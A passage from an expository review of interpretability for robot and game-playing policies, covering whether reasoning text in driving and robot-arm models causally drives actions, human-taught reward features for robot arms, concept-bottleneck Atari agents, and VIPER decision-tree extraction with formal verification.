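Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding the path alone, but its path was slightly less accurate. It was about 4 points more consistent than the version rewarded for agreeing with expert reasoning. It did best on the pairs that connect the text with the path, but worse than the expert-reasoning version on whether the description matched the scene.

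Gemini also judged these results, which gave Pinocchio's car an advantage because it had learned from Gemini's labels. A network can earn the reward by letting the text determine the path, or by still choosing the path from the image and getting better at writing text to match. The second would only make the text more plausible, and the scores don't show which happened. Foutter and colleagues also trained a version using swapped-in text, which is closer to an intervention. Its consistency was 43.9%, hardly above the path-only version's, but that score wouldn't show whether the text had gained more influence over the path.

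Foutter and colleagues also tested the cars on 66 scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained car planned a suitable path in 31.8% of them, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. Its text and path both responded properly to the hazard, and for matching reasons, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6%. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five scenes instead of three. In all their tests, they judged planned paths without having the car drive them, so the results don't show how it would cope with the effects of its own actions.

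### Robot arms that write a plan

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this kind of text for robot arms. Before each movement, their version of OpenVLA writes six things in a fixed order:

1. the task in its own words
2. a plan
3. the current step of the plan
4. a simple movement, such as "move left"
5. the position of the gripper in the image
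6. the names and positions of the objects in view

The 2.5 million moments in the training data had no written reasoning, so the researchers generated it with other AI models. An object detector supplied the positions, the robot's recorded motion supplied the movements, and a language model wrote plans to match. The training text therefore consisted of post-hoc explanations of what a human operator had made the arm do. The robot learned to write such text before acting.

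With a familiar camera view, the robot that wrote out its reasoning succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for an OpenVLA model trained on the same robot data without reasoning. A version that wrote only about the steps of the task reached 48%, so most of the improvement appeared when the robot also wrote about positions and movements.

The text also helped people find faults. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, the researchers let a person interrupt once per attempt with a comment such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, and the robot carried on from the corrected text. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Robots without reasoning text gained less when the same kind of correction was added to their instructions.

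This shows that the text can steer the arm, but not that the robot's own text caused its movements when nobody corrected it, since the person also supplied information that the robot lacked. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the robot could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that in practice the text and actions often matched closely.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, separated the text from the instruction. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements, on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene. The objects in view were compatible with all ten tasks, so only words could tell the robot which one to do. They ran 600 attempts under each condition:

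| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong object named | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object named | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the researchers generated the correct text by running the model separately with the right instruction and the current image. They then passed only that text to the robot, which still had the wrong instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, with improvement on all ten tasks. The text therefore did more than describe the image, since it was the robot's only source of information about the correct goal.

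The robot was still 38.0 points short of normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted before running the test. The instruction evidently has a strong influence of its own, but some of the gap could come from giving the robot two conflicting texts or from how the researchers inserted the text. Wrong reasoning text can also mislead the robot when its instruction is correct.

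Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA when they corrected its reasoning and left the instruction unchanged. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The text had some effect, since the outcome changed in 145 attempts, but it didn't help overall, because 68 of these went from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

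In another 100 attempts, the researchers replaced the robot's text altogether or removed it. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

They also compared the text with the gripper's movement. After the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time and barely moved the rest of the time. Some of the stillness may be consistent with the text, since a gripper that already holds an object doesn't need to move when the text mentions grasping, but the wrong movements are harder to reconcile with it.

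### When the image leaves the goal open

Whether the text matters seems to depend more on whether the policy can determine what to do without it than on whether the robot is a car or an arm. Together, Manalu and colleagues' results on cars and Trinh and colleagues' results on an arm suggest that text matters for arms but not for cars. But Karnik and colleagues found nearly the reverse, using one of the same cars and the same family of arm policy.

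In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, only the reasoning text contained the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' arm experiments, the instruction was correct, and better text added little the robot could use. Trinh and colleagues also tried three other groups of tasks, in which the scene determines more of the goal, and the reasoning text had much less influence. Grant and colleagues had found the same pattern when they removed the instruction.

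A car usually has less to decide than a robot, because the road, the traffic and its own recent motion often leave only one sensible path. A sentence describing that path adds nothing. The text can matter when the image is ambiguous, such as when it's unclear which of two traffic lights applies to the car's lane. That would explain why correcting Alpamayo-1.5's text helped mainly on difficult clips.

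Words are also better at choosing between manoeuvres than at specifying their shape. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that makes navigation decisions and plans paths. Replacing the model's reasoning text cut its score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. A second test, meant to rule out the model simply copying phrases such as "turn right", caused a similar drop. But the average error of its planned paths rose only from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. If Alpamayo-1.5 works the same way, its text should influence whether it brakes more than exactly where it drives in the lane, which is roughly what the two studies found.

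*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in self-driving cars, gives the example of a rubbish bin and a stalled car. The two have little in common as words, but a driver has to steer around both.

This suggests that "A person is in the way" may have little to do with why the corridor robot stopped, since the camera already shows the person. "Room 12 is to the left" is more likely to affect which way the robot turns at a junction, unless a sign is also in view. These are guesses based on studies that used different models and measures. An engineer who wanted to rely on either sentence would have to edit it and see whether the robot's behavior changed.

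### Training on reasoning and then leaving it out

It may seem odd that learning to write reasoning improves robots if DeepThinkVLA can do as well with no text. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) gives three possible explanations. Predicting the text may give the network better internal representations. The easier parts of the text, such as simple movements, may be stepping stones to the full task. Or the extra words may help simply because the network does more computation before it acts.

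*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026) supports the view that much of the benefit of written reasoning comes during training. It introduces ERVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained with reasoning text for almost a million recorded robot runs. The network has to predict this text from the images and the instruction, which requires it to represent things like where the cup is and which way the gripper should move. The part that produces movements can use those representations directly.

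ERVLA was trained with *reasoning dropout*, which randomly switches the reasoning off for some examples so that the robot also learns to act without it. On a benchmark that changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time without writing any reasoning, while a version trained without reasoning text succeeded 70.8% of the time. ERVLA did no extra computation at run time, so that can't explain the difference, but we can't tell from this result which of the other two explanations is right.

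The content of the training text also mattered. On a harder benchmark with a starting success rate of 19.0%, adding descriptions of the goal lowered success by 1.2 percentage points, adding descriptions of movement raised it by 4.1, and adding every type of text raised it by 8.2. Descriptions of movement helped the robot more than any other single type of text, but a person asking why the robot did something would probably want to know its goal.

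Writing the text at run time has practical drawbacks. Zawalski and colleagues' robot needed 350 tokens for each decision, compared with 7 without reasoning. Each token is also another chance for a mistake that affects what follows. If each one had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 350 right would be about 70%. In the ERVLA experiments, when a model wrote reasoning and then movements in a single sequence, adding more datasets of reasoning eventually made it worse. In the same study's tests on real robots, Zawalski and colleagues' method succeeded 24% of the time and ERVLA 55%.

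So developers have good reasons to train robots on reasoning text and then switch the text off. Tang and colleagues describe the same trend in driving, where text may be most useful as a training aid. But once a robot stops writing out its reasoning, people have nothing to read or correct. Engineers have to go back to heat maps, probes and the other methods for opaque networks to find out why it acted.

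Switching a robot's written reasoning back on after an accident would not recover its reasons for the action it took. The robot would be writing about a decision it had made without writing anything, and it might choose a different action when it writes first. Its account would be a post-hoc explanation, even if it looked like the reasoning the network had learned from.

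## A robot arm taught its features by people

In their review of robot learning, Bobu and colleagues argue for building in interpretability from the start because people can't always wait for a failure and study it afterwards. A self-driving car's first failure, for example, may be a crash. They would rather have people read and correct a robot's representation before deployment, which is easier if the robot represents the task much as a person does.

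### Measuring whether two representations match

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop. Someone watching may care about two things, the mug's distance from the laptop and its tilt. These are the person's features, $\phi_H$. The robot has its own list of numbers, $\phi_R$, which it computes from its sensors. Bobu and colleagues score the match between the two as

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

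Here $o_R$ and $o_H$ are what the robot and the person observe in the same situation $s$. $F$ is a linear map, so it can only multiply the robot's numbers by fixed weights and add the results. The first term is the error that remains after the best such map converts the robot's numbers into the person's. The second is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each number in the robot's representation. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero mean a better match.

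The table shows three situations, with distance in tens of centimetres. A tilt of 1 means the mug is tipping. Robot A stores distance and tilt in scrambled form, and Robot B stores only distance.

| Situation | Distance | Tilt | Robot A, first number | Robot A, second number | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Neither of Robot A's numbers means anything to a person, but half their sum is the distance and half their difference is the tilt, so the error is 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for using two numbers is 0.2, and the score is −0.2.

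For Robot B, the best linear estimate of the tilt is one third of the distance. This gives 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, while the true values are 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1, and the score is −1.1. A more complex map would not help much, because Robot B stores the same number in situations 2 and 3, although the mug is upright in one and tipping in the other.

Bobu and colleagues restrict $F$ to linear maps so that the person's features are easy to recover. A large neural network might extract distance and tilt from raw pixels, but people would have to label many images to train it. The penalty on the representation's size is meant to keep out irrelevant details, which a robot could mistake for things that matter.

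They say that explainability then comes "almost for free". Once somebody has found $F$, the robot can show people situations labelled with the translated values, such as "20 cm from the laptop, tipping". What remains is to present the translation in words or pictures that people understand. As with a linear probe, a technician could learn from this that Robot A had registered the tilt, but not whether the tilt affected its movements. To get a faithful explanation, engineers would have to make the robot decide using the translated values, or test by intervention whether those values affect its decisions.

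The formula is more useful as a definition than as a tool, since nobody has a complete list of what a person cares about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way of solving it. The formula also penalises a robot for useful knowledge that people lack. If the arm monitored its motors' temperature, the extra number would add a penalty of 0.1 without reducing the error, because the person's list doesn't include temperature. Bobu and colleagues discuss such cases separately and suggest that the robot could teach the person the missing feature.

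### Teaching a missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a way to get features from people directly. Their robot arm, like many others, chooses its path by a *reward*, a score for how well a path suits the person:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\tau)$$

$\Phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path $\tau$, and the weight $\theta_i$ sets how much that feature matters. Suppose the arm has features for the mug's tilt and its height above the table, but none for the laptop. The arm carries the mug of coffee over the laptop, and the person pushes the arm aside.

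The robot first has to work out whether its features can account for the push. A longer version of the study, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, gives the calculation. The robot looks at how the push changed its known features, then finds the push $a_H^*$ that would have achieved the same change most efficiently. Its confidence in its features is

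$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H \rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^* \rVert^2}$$

If the person pushed with a strength of 5 but a push of 1 could have changed the mug's height by the same amount, the value is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. If the same change needed a push of 4.9, the value is about 1. A low value suggests that the person pushed for a reason that none of the robot's features capture. When the value falls below a preset threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*.

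To give a trace, the person places the mug directly over the laptop and then guides the arm away until the distance seems comfortable. The missing feature, closeness to the laptop, should fall steadily along the way. The person repeats this from several directions and heights. Only the order of the positions matters, so the person never has to put a number on closeness, which people do unreliably. Each pair of positions in a trace gives one comparison, with the earlier position taken as closer. A trace of 31 positions, the average in the 2022 study, gives 465 comparisons.

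A small neural network $\phi$ then learns to reproduce these comparisons. The probability it gives to position $s$ having more of the feature than position $s'$ is

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

and training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{s \succ s'} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \mu \sum_{s \sim s'} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

The first sum covers the pairs within each trace. If the network outputs 0.9 over the laptop and 0.2 further away, it gives the right order a probability of 0.67, and the pair adds 0.40 to the loss. If the outputs were swapped, the pair would add 1.10. The second sum covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces. The two points in each pair should have equal values, so this sum is smallest when the network gives them the same output. Its weight in the loss is $\mu$.

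The robot adds the finished feature to its reward with a weight of 0, then uses the person's original push to update that weight. Suppose the closeness values add up to 8 along the robot's planned path and to 3 along the path the person pushed it onto. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to −0.5. Closeness to the laptop now lowers the reward, and the robot plans a new path.

This reward gives an exact answer to a question such as "Why did you go around the laptop instead of over it?" At a weight of −0.5, the detour gains 2.5 points on closeness. If it loses 1 point because the mug travels higher above the table, it still scores 1.5 points higher overall. Anyone who doubts the explanation can set the closeness weight to 0 and see whether the arm goes over the laptop again. But people can only check the comparison between paths this way. They cannot follow the planner's search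 through all the possible paths, and the network that computes closeness is as hard to read as any other network.

### What twelve people managed to teach

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real seven-joint arm, using traces from someone who knew the method well. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or closeness to the laptop. A more complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from passing over either of two objects or between them, needed more traces and was learned less precisely.

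Twelve people then taught three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and closeness to a person, which counted for more in front of the person than at their side. Each participant gave ten traces per feature, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. The participants' features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference between the participants' features and the expert's was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference, and Bobu and colleagues don't conclude that the two were equally good.

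Participants mostly found it easy to think of traces, though several complained about the mouse. Those who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results, so people may have some sense of when their teaching has worked. All 12 participants had a technical background, 11 were men, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study did not test whether people who push an arm aside can identify why they did it and turn that reason into traces.

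The researchers also compared rewards built on these features with rewards that a network learned directly from positions in complete demonstrations of the task. The network used a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour. When the robot was missing only one feature, the participants' features led to more accurate rewards, even though the network had the advantage of demonstrations from an expert guiding the real arm.

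In the 2022 study, the robot started with no features. According to the later review, features taught by an expert cut the alignment error by two-thirds, but features taught by participants did not reliably reduce it. One noisy feature among good ones had still helped, but a reward made entirely of noisy features did not clearly outperform the network. Bobu and colleagues suspect the simulator was the problem, since it is hard to show three-dimensional distances with a mouse. A study with a real arm could settle whether it was.

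The "alignment error" in these experiments is the error in the final reward. The "raw" input was a list of 27 coordinates for the arm's joints and nearby objects, so the researchers assumed that the robot already knew where the objects were. The results therefore support teaching features to a robot that already has a working vision system. They do not show how well a network could learn closeness to a laptop from camera images, which Bobu and colleagues leave for future work.

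Teaching also takes time. For a reward with three features, the expert gave up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, while the network got up to 30 demonstrations. Because traces were shorter than demonstrations, the expert's set had about 1,100 recorded positions, compared with 1,900 in the network's. The person still has to guide the arm up to 33 times, but this effort is easier to justify if the robot can use the same feature in other tasks.

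### Raw observations, feature sets, embeddings and graphs

The review compares four kinds of representation: raw observations, feature sets, graphs and *embeddings*. Graphs store objects and the relations between them, such as "mug on table". Embeddings are lists of numbers that a network learns all together. Some networks learn them without human labels, by solving practice problems such as reconstructing an image or predicting what happens next. Others also learn from people, for example from their judgements of which behaviours are similar.

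| Representation | Does it contain what matters? | What people have to do | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Give many varied demonstrations | No |
| Feature set | Only what people have included | Write or teach each feature | Yes |
| Embedding without human labels | Perhaps, but often mixed together | Invent suitable practice problems | Perhaps, if they designed it |
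| Embedding with human labels | More likely | Label or compare examples | Perhaps, if they designed it |
| Graph | Only what people have included | Specify objects and relations | Yes |

Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure improves alignment but always takes more human effort. Someone who avoids writing features has to collect demonstrations or design practice problems instead. Readable representations are also the most likely to leave something out.

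Only a few studies had measured alignment, and none included graphs. In one, an embedding trained partly on human data was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, embeddings trained on people's judgements usually did best, but they did badly with too few judgements. On a robot arm, embeddings trained without human labels were no better than raw observations and sometimes slightly worse, though they did better in a simple grid world.

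Close alignment with human representations doesn't guarantee good performance. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, describes image-recognition networks that matched human similarity judgements poorly until researchers added a learned linear map. Networks that recognised objects better often matched people worse. In another study, models that were either highly aligned or highly misaligned with people learned new tasks from less data than those in between. The case for aligned representations is therefore stronger for helping people understand and correct a robot than for improving its performance.

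### People cannot list everything that matters

Designers will leave things out of any list of features. The feature-trace method partly addresses this by letting a person add a feature when its absence becomes obvious. But someone has to be there to push the arm before it spills coffee on the keyboard. Some features are also hard to teach. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which is so abstract that people might not know how to begin a trace.

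Even a complete list doesn't settle the matter, because people may not attend to everything on it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes the laptop at 10 cm in one demonstration, 40 cm in another and 25 cm in a third. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration is

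$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is how much feature $i$ matters to the person and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations. If either is zero, the feature has no influence, so the robot cannot tell indifference from inattention by watching.

Their robot therefore asks for help when it is uncertain about a feature. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter. If the variation looks too large, the robot fills in a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a sentence than with no guidance or after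 watching the robot move. There is more reason to think the sentence is faithful than the learned rationales for Frogger, because it comes from the same calculation that leads the robot to ask. But a language model first estimates which features are likely to matter, and the robot probably won't ask about a feature that the model rates as irrelevant.

Other recent systems use language models to edit the list itself. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which takes a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can then make three changes:

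1. Add a feature for distance to the laptop.
2. Generalise the feature to cover all electronic devices.
3. Remove a feature that seems irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The researchers scored each system's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. On a simulated navigation task that needed all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99. A system that could only add features scored 0.69, one that started with a long list and removed features scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.78. In longer sequences with a simulated arm, the other systems got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they collected irrelevant features. FLEX kept performing well even on the earlier stages, so it did not seem to remove features it still needed.

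Twelve people who tried FLEX rated it higher for understanding their intent than the add-only and remove-only systems. But as in the feature-trace study, the researchers told participants which preference to express. FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, so it readily infers that someone who protects a laptop also wants to protect a phone, but it has trouble with personal or counterintuitive preferences, which designers are least likely to have thought of.

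In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model identifies which parts of a scene matter for an instruction. They described a scene with a robot arm, a table, a laptop and a person using 19 numbers, and asked the model which were relevant. For clear instructions, it included every relevant number, but about 21% of its choices were irrelevant. For vague ones, such as "Stay away", which names no object, it missed 9% of the relevant numbers and 47% of its choices were irrelevant. When a language model first clarified the vague instruction by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path, the share of irrelevant choices fell to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose to 12%.

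These mistakes matter less if the robot doesn't treat the language model's choices as final. Deleting every number the model left out worked poorly. Hwang and colleagues did better by keeping all the numbers and discouraging the reward from depending on the ones left out. An earlier language-based method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as their system. Their system also chose better paths than the earlier method on a real arm, although two experts had to guide the arm through 1,200 demonstrations for that experiment.

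### A named feature may not mean what its name says

The person who gives the traces may call the new feature "closeness to the laptop", but the network only learns to output a number that decreases along each trace. If the arm's elbow also drops whenever the mug moves away from the laptop, a network that mostly measured elbow height would fit the traces just as well. The robot would then report that it was avoiding the laptop when it was keeping its elbow down.

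Bobu and colleagues had a version of this problem. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the networks frequently learned coincidental patterns. Reducing the list to 36 numbers did not fully solve this. Two features, closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop in a new place, were still much less accurate than when the network received only positions. For their main results, the researchers gave each network only positions or only orientations. An automatic procedure chose correctly between them about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the feature worse.

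Moving the laptop is a good way to test whether the feature matches its name. If the laptop is in the same spot in every trace, the network could learn closeness to that part of the table instead of closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore included a feature for which they moved the laptop between traces, then tested the network with the laptop somewhere new. The network learned the feature well, but they collected 40 traces to draw on instead of the usual 20. Agents with a concept bottleneck face a related problem, since a named value can carry information that its name doesn't mention.

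Participants in the user study could also view a 3D picture of their feature's values across the arm's reach. This is the kind of explanation by labelled examples that the review proposes, and it would reveal a feature that peaked in the wrong place. Because the picture was organised by the position of the hand, it would be harder to spot a feature that depended on the elbow.

Hwang and colleagues build a version of the intervention test into training. For each number $j$ that the language model considers irrelevant, they change it at random and penalise any change in the reward $r$:

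$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one, and $s^{(j)}$ is the situation after the change. If moving the table raises the reward from 3.0 to 3.4 when the table shouldn't matter, the penalty is 0.4. In tests on the real arm, changing the irrelevant numbers affected this reward less than the other methods' rewards. This is direct evidence that the list of relevant numbers describes what the reward depends on, although the reward is still a neural network that nobody can read.

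Researchers can also deliberately make a feature's meaning depend on context. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) point out that distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is off. They show people two situations, ask in which one the robot better respects a feature such as distance from the stove, and use the answers to adjust that feature to its context. In simulation, robots with these adjusted features needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences to learn an accurate reward. Twelve people successfully taught their own preferences this way, and those preferences differed from person to person.

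The adjusted feature is more useful to the robot, but "stove distance" is no longer a good name for it. When the stove is off, an arm directly above it can get the same value as one on the other side of the kitchen. Someone who reads that value as a distance will think the robot's sensors have failed. A label such as "safe from the stove" would be more accurate, but its meaning would differ slightly depending on who taught the feature.

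FLEX avoids part of the problem by having the language model write each feature as a short program. A technician can read the program for "distance to electronic devices" and see exactly what it calculates, which nobody can do with a network trained on traces. But the program can be right while its inputs are wrong, as with the corridor robot's stopping rule. For example, the vision system might describe a tablet computer as a serving tray.

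## Agents built from named concepts and decision trees

The robot arm that learned "closeness to the laptop" from people still passed its features to a planner, and nobody can follow all the paths a planner considers. Researchers have also made this last step readable in game-playing agents, where a person can trace each move through a short series of questions about named quantities.

### Three layers from the screen to a move

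Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe agents that play Atari games and call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot has three layers:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each object has a class, such as "ball", and properties such as its size, colour, and current and previous position.
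2. A relation extractor applies fixed formulas to the objects. It outputs named values, such as the ball's speed or the vertical distance between two paddles, and can pass some properties on unchanged.
3. An action selector chooses the move from these values alone.

With $s_t$ for the frames, $\Omega_t$ for the objects and $\Gamma_t$ for the relations, the policy is

$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

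This is a concept bottleneck with two readable layers, the objects and the relations. Neural networks are easier to train by trial and error than decision trees, so Delfosse and colleagues first train a small network to select actions, then fit a tree to it and use the tree to play. In one frame of a skiing game, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

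The relations matter because each question in such a tree compares one number with a threshold. A tree that receives the heights of the ball and the paddle separately can't subtract one from the other, so it needs many questions to work out which is higher. Removing the relation layer made the trees worse on six of nine games, but it made a noticeable difference to the neural version on only one, since a network can do the subtraction itself.

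### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, the SCoBot's tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In a sample of 100,000 frames, the correlation between the two heights was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

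Scores in the original game could not show whether the agent was following the ball or the opponent. As long as the opponent follows the ball, both strategies produce nearly the same moves and win about as many points. To tell them apart, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the original game.

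Heat maps of those deep networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that they were playing sensibly. The collapse is weaker evidence about the networks than about the SCoBot, whose tree shows what it was using. The networks had never seen a Pong screen without an opponent, and they might have failed for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, and they treat the results from both versions as evidence against the heat maps.

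The researchers corrected the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game, it won by an average of 17.5 points out of a possible 21, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot that used the opponent and 16.4 for a deep network. Engineers could also try to fix a deep network, for instance by training it on altered games, but they would first have to suspect the opponent's paddle. Even with the SCoBot, a person had to read the tree and find its use of the paddle odd, because nothing in the tree marks the paddle as a bad cue.

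### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues call a SCoBot "guided" if people have removed concepts they consider unimportant or added rewards based on the concepts. The table shows average scores, where higher is better:

| Game | Guided SCoBot | Unguided SCoBot | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 137.4 | 106.6 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 |
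| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 |

The SCoBots paper concludes that its agents do at least as well as deep networks on every game. That is roughly right, but the guided agent did clearly worse than the network at Boxing. The unguided agent did better than the network there, so the bottleneck itself was probably not the cause. The people guiding the agent had removed the boxers' previous positions, which may have been a mistake.

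The comparison also favours SCoBots because they received the objects' positions from the game's memory, while the deep networks had to learn from pixels. On an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat the player's last action, the same kind of deep network scored 20.9 at Pong and 13,297 at Kangaroo. The table therefore shows that named concepts can be enough to play these games well, but not that they work better than learning from pixels.

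Some of the guided agents' gains came from the extra rewards, which named concepts made easy to write. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded progress towards the joey, and the agent then completed the level. But a reward could still be wrong. In Skiing, they rewarded the agent for staying close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

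### Copying a network into a tree

VIPER is the method that turns a SCoBot's network into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted policies they could prove safe, which is much easier with a tree than with a network.

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its actions and fit a tree to them, but this treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER instead gives each state $s$ a weight:

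$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the network afterward. $V^*(s)$ is the total if the agent follows the network now as well. The weight is therefore the future reward the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action instead of the network's choice.

Suppose the corridor robot has a person in front of it. Stopping leads to a total reward of 10 and driving on leads to −90, so the weight is 100. In an empty corridor, driving on leads to 10 and stopping to 9, so the weight is 1. If the robot meets both situations equally often, the one with the person will appear 100 times as often in the tree's training data. VIPER has five steps:

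1. Run the network and record each state it meets and the action it takes.
2. Draw a training set from the record, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree, and add to the record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is needed because a tree's mistakes can take it into states the network never met. The table shows the resulting trees. Each question and each final action counts as one node:

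| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many.

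### What Bastani and colleagues proved

In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, so the player loses only by missing the ball. Bastani and colleagues wrote the game's physics and the decision tree as one set of linear conditions and had a solver look for any starting state from which the tree would lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is above a set minimum. Each check took less than five seconds.

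Their other proofs are more limited. For the cart, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. They also proved that a different tree returns the pole to balance from a small region around the upright position, again using approximate physics. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they only computed, at five randomly chosen states, how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its move. This took under three seconds per state. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

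Proving properties of neural policies remains difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees as a major barrier to using such policies where safety is critical.

### When a tree explains and when it controls

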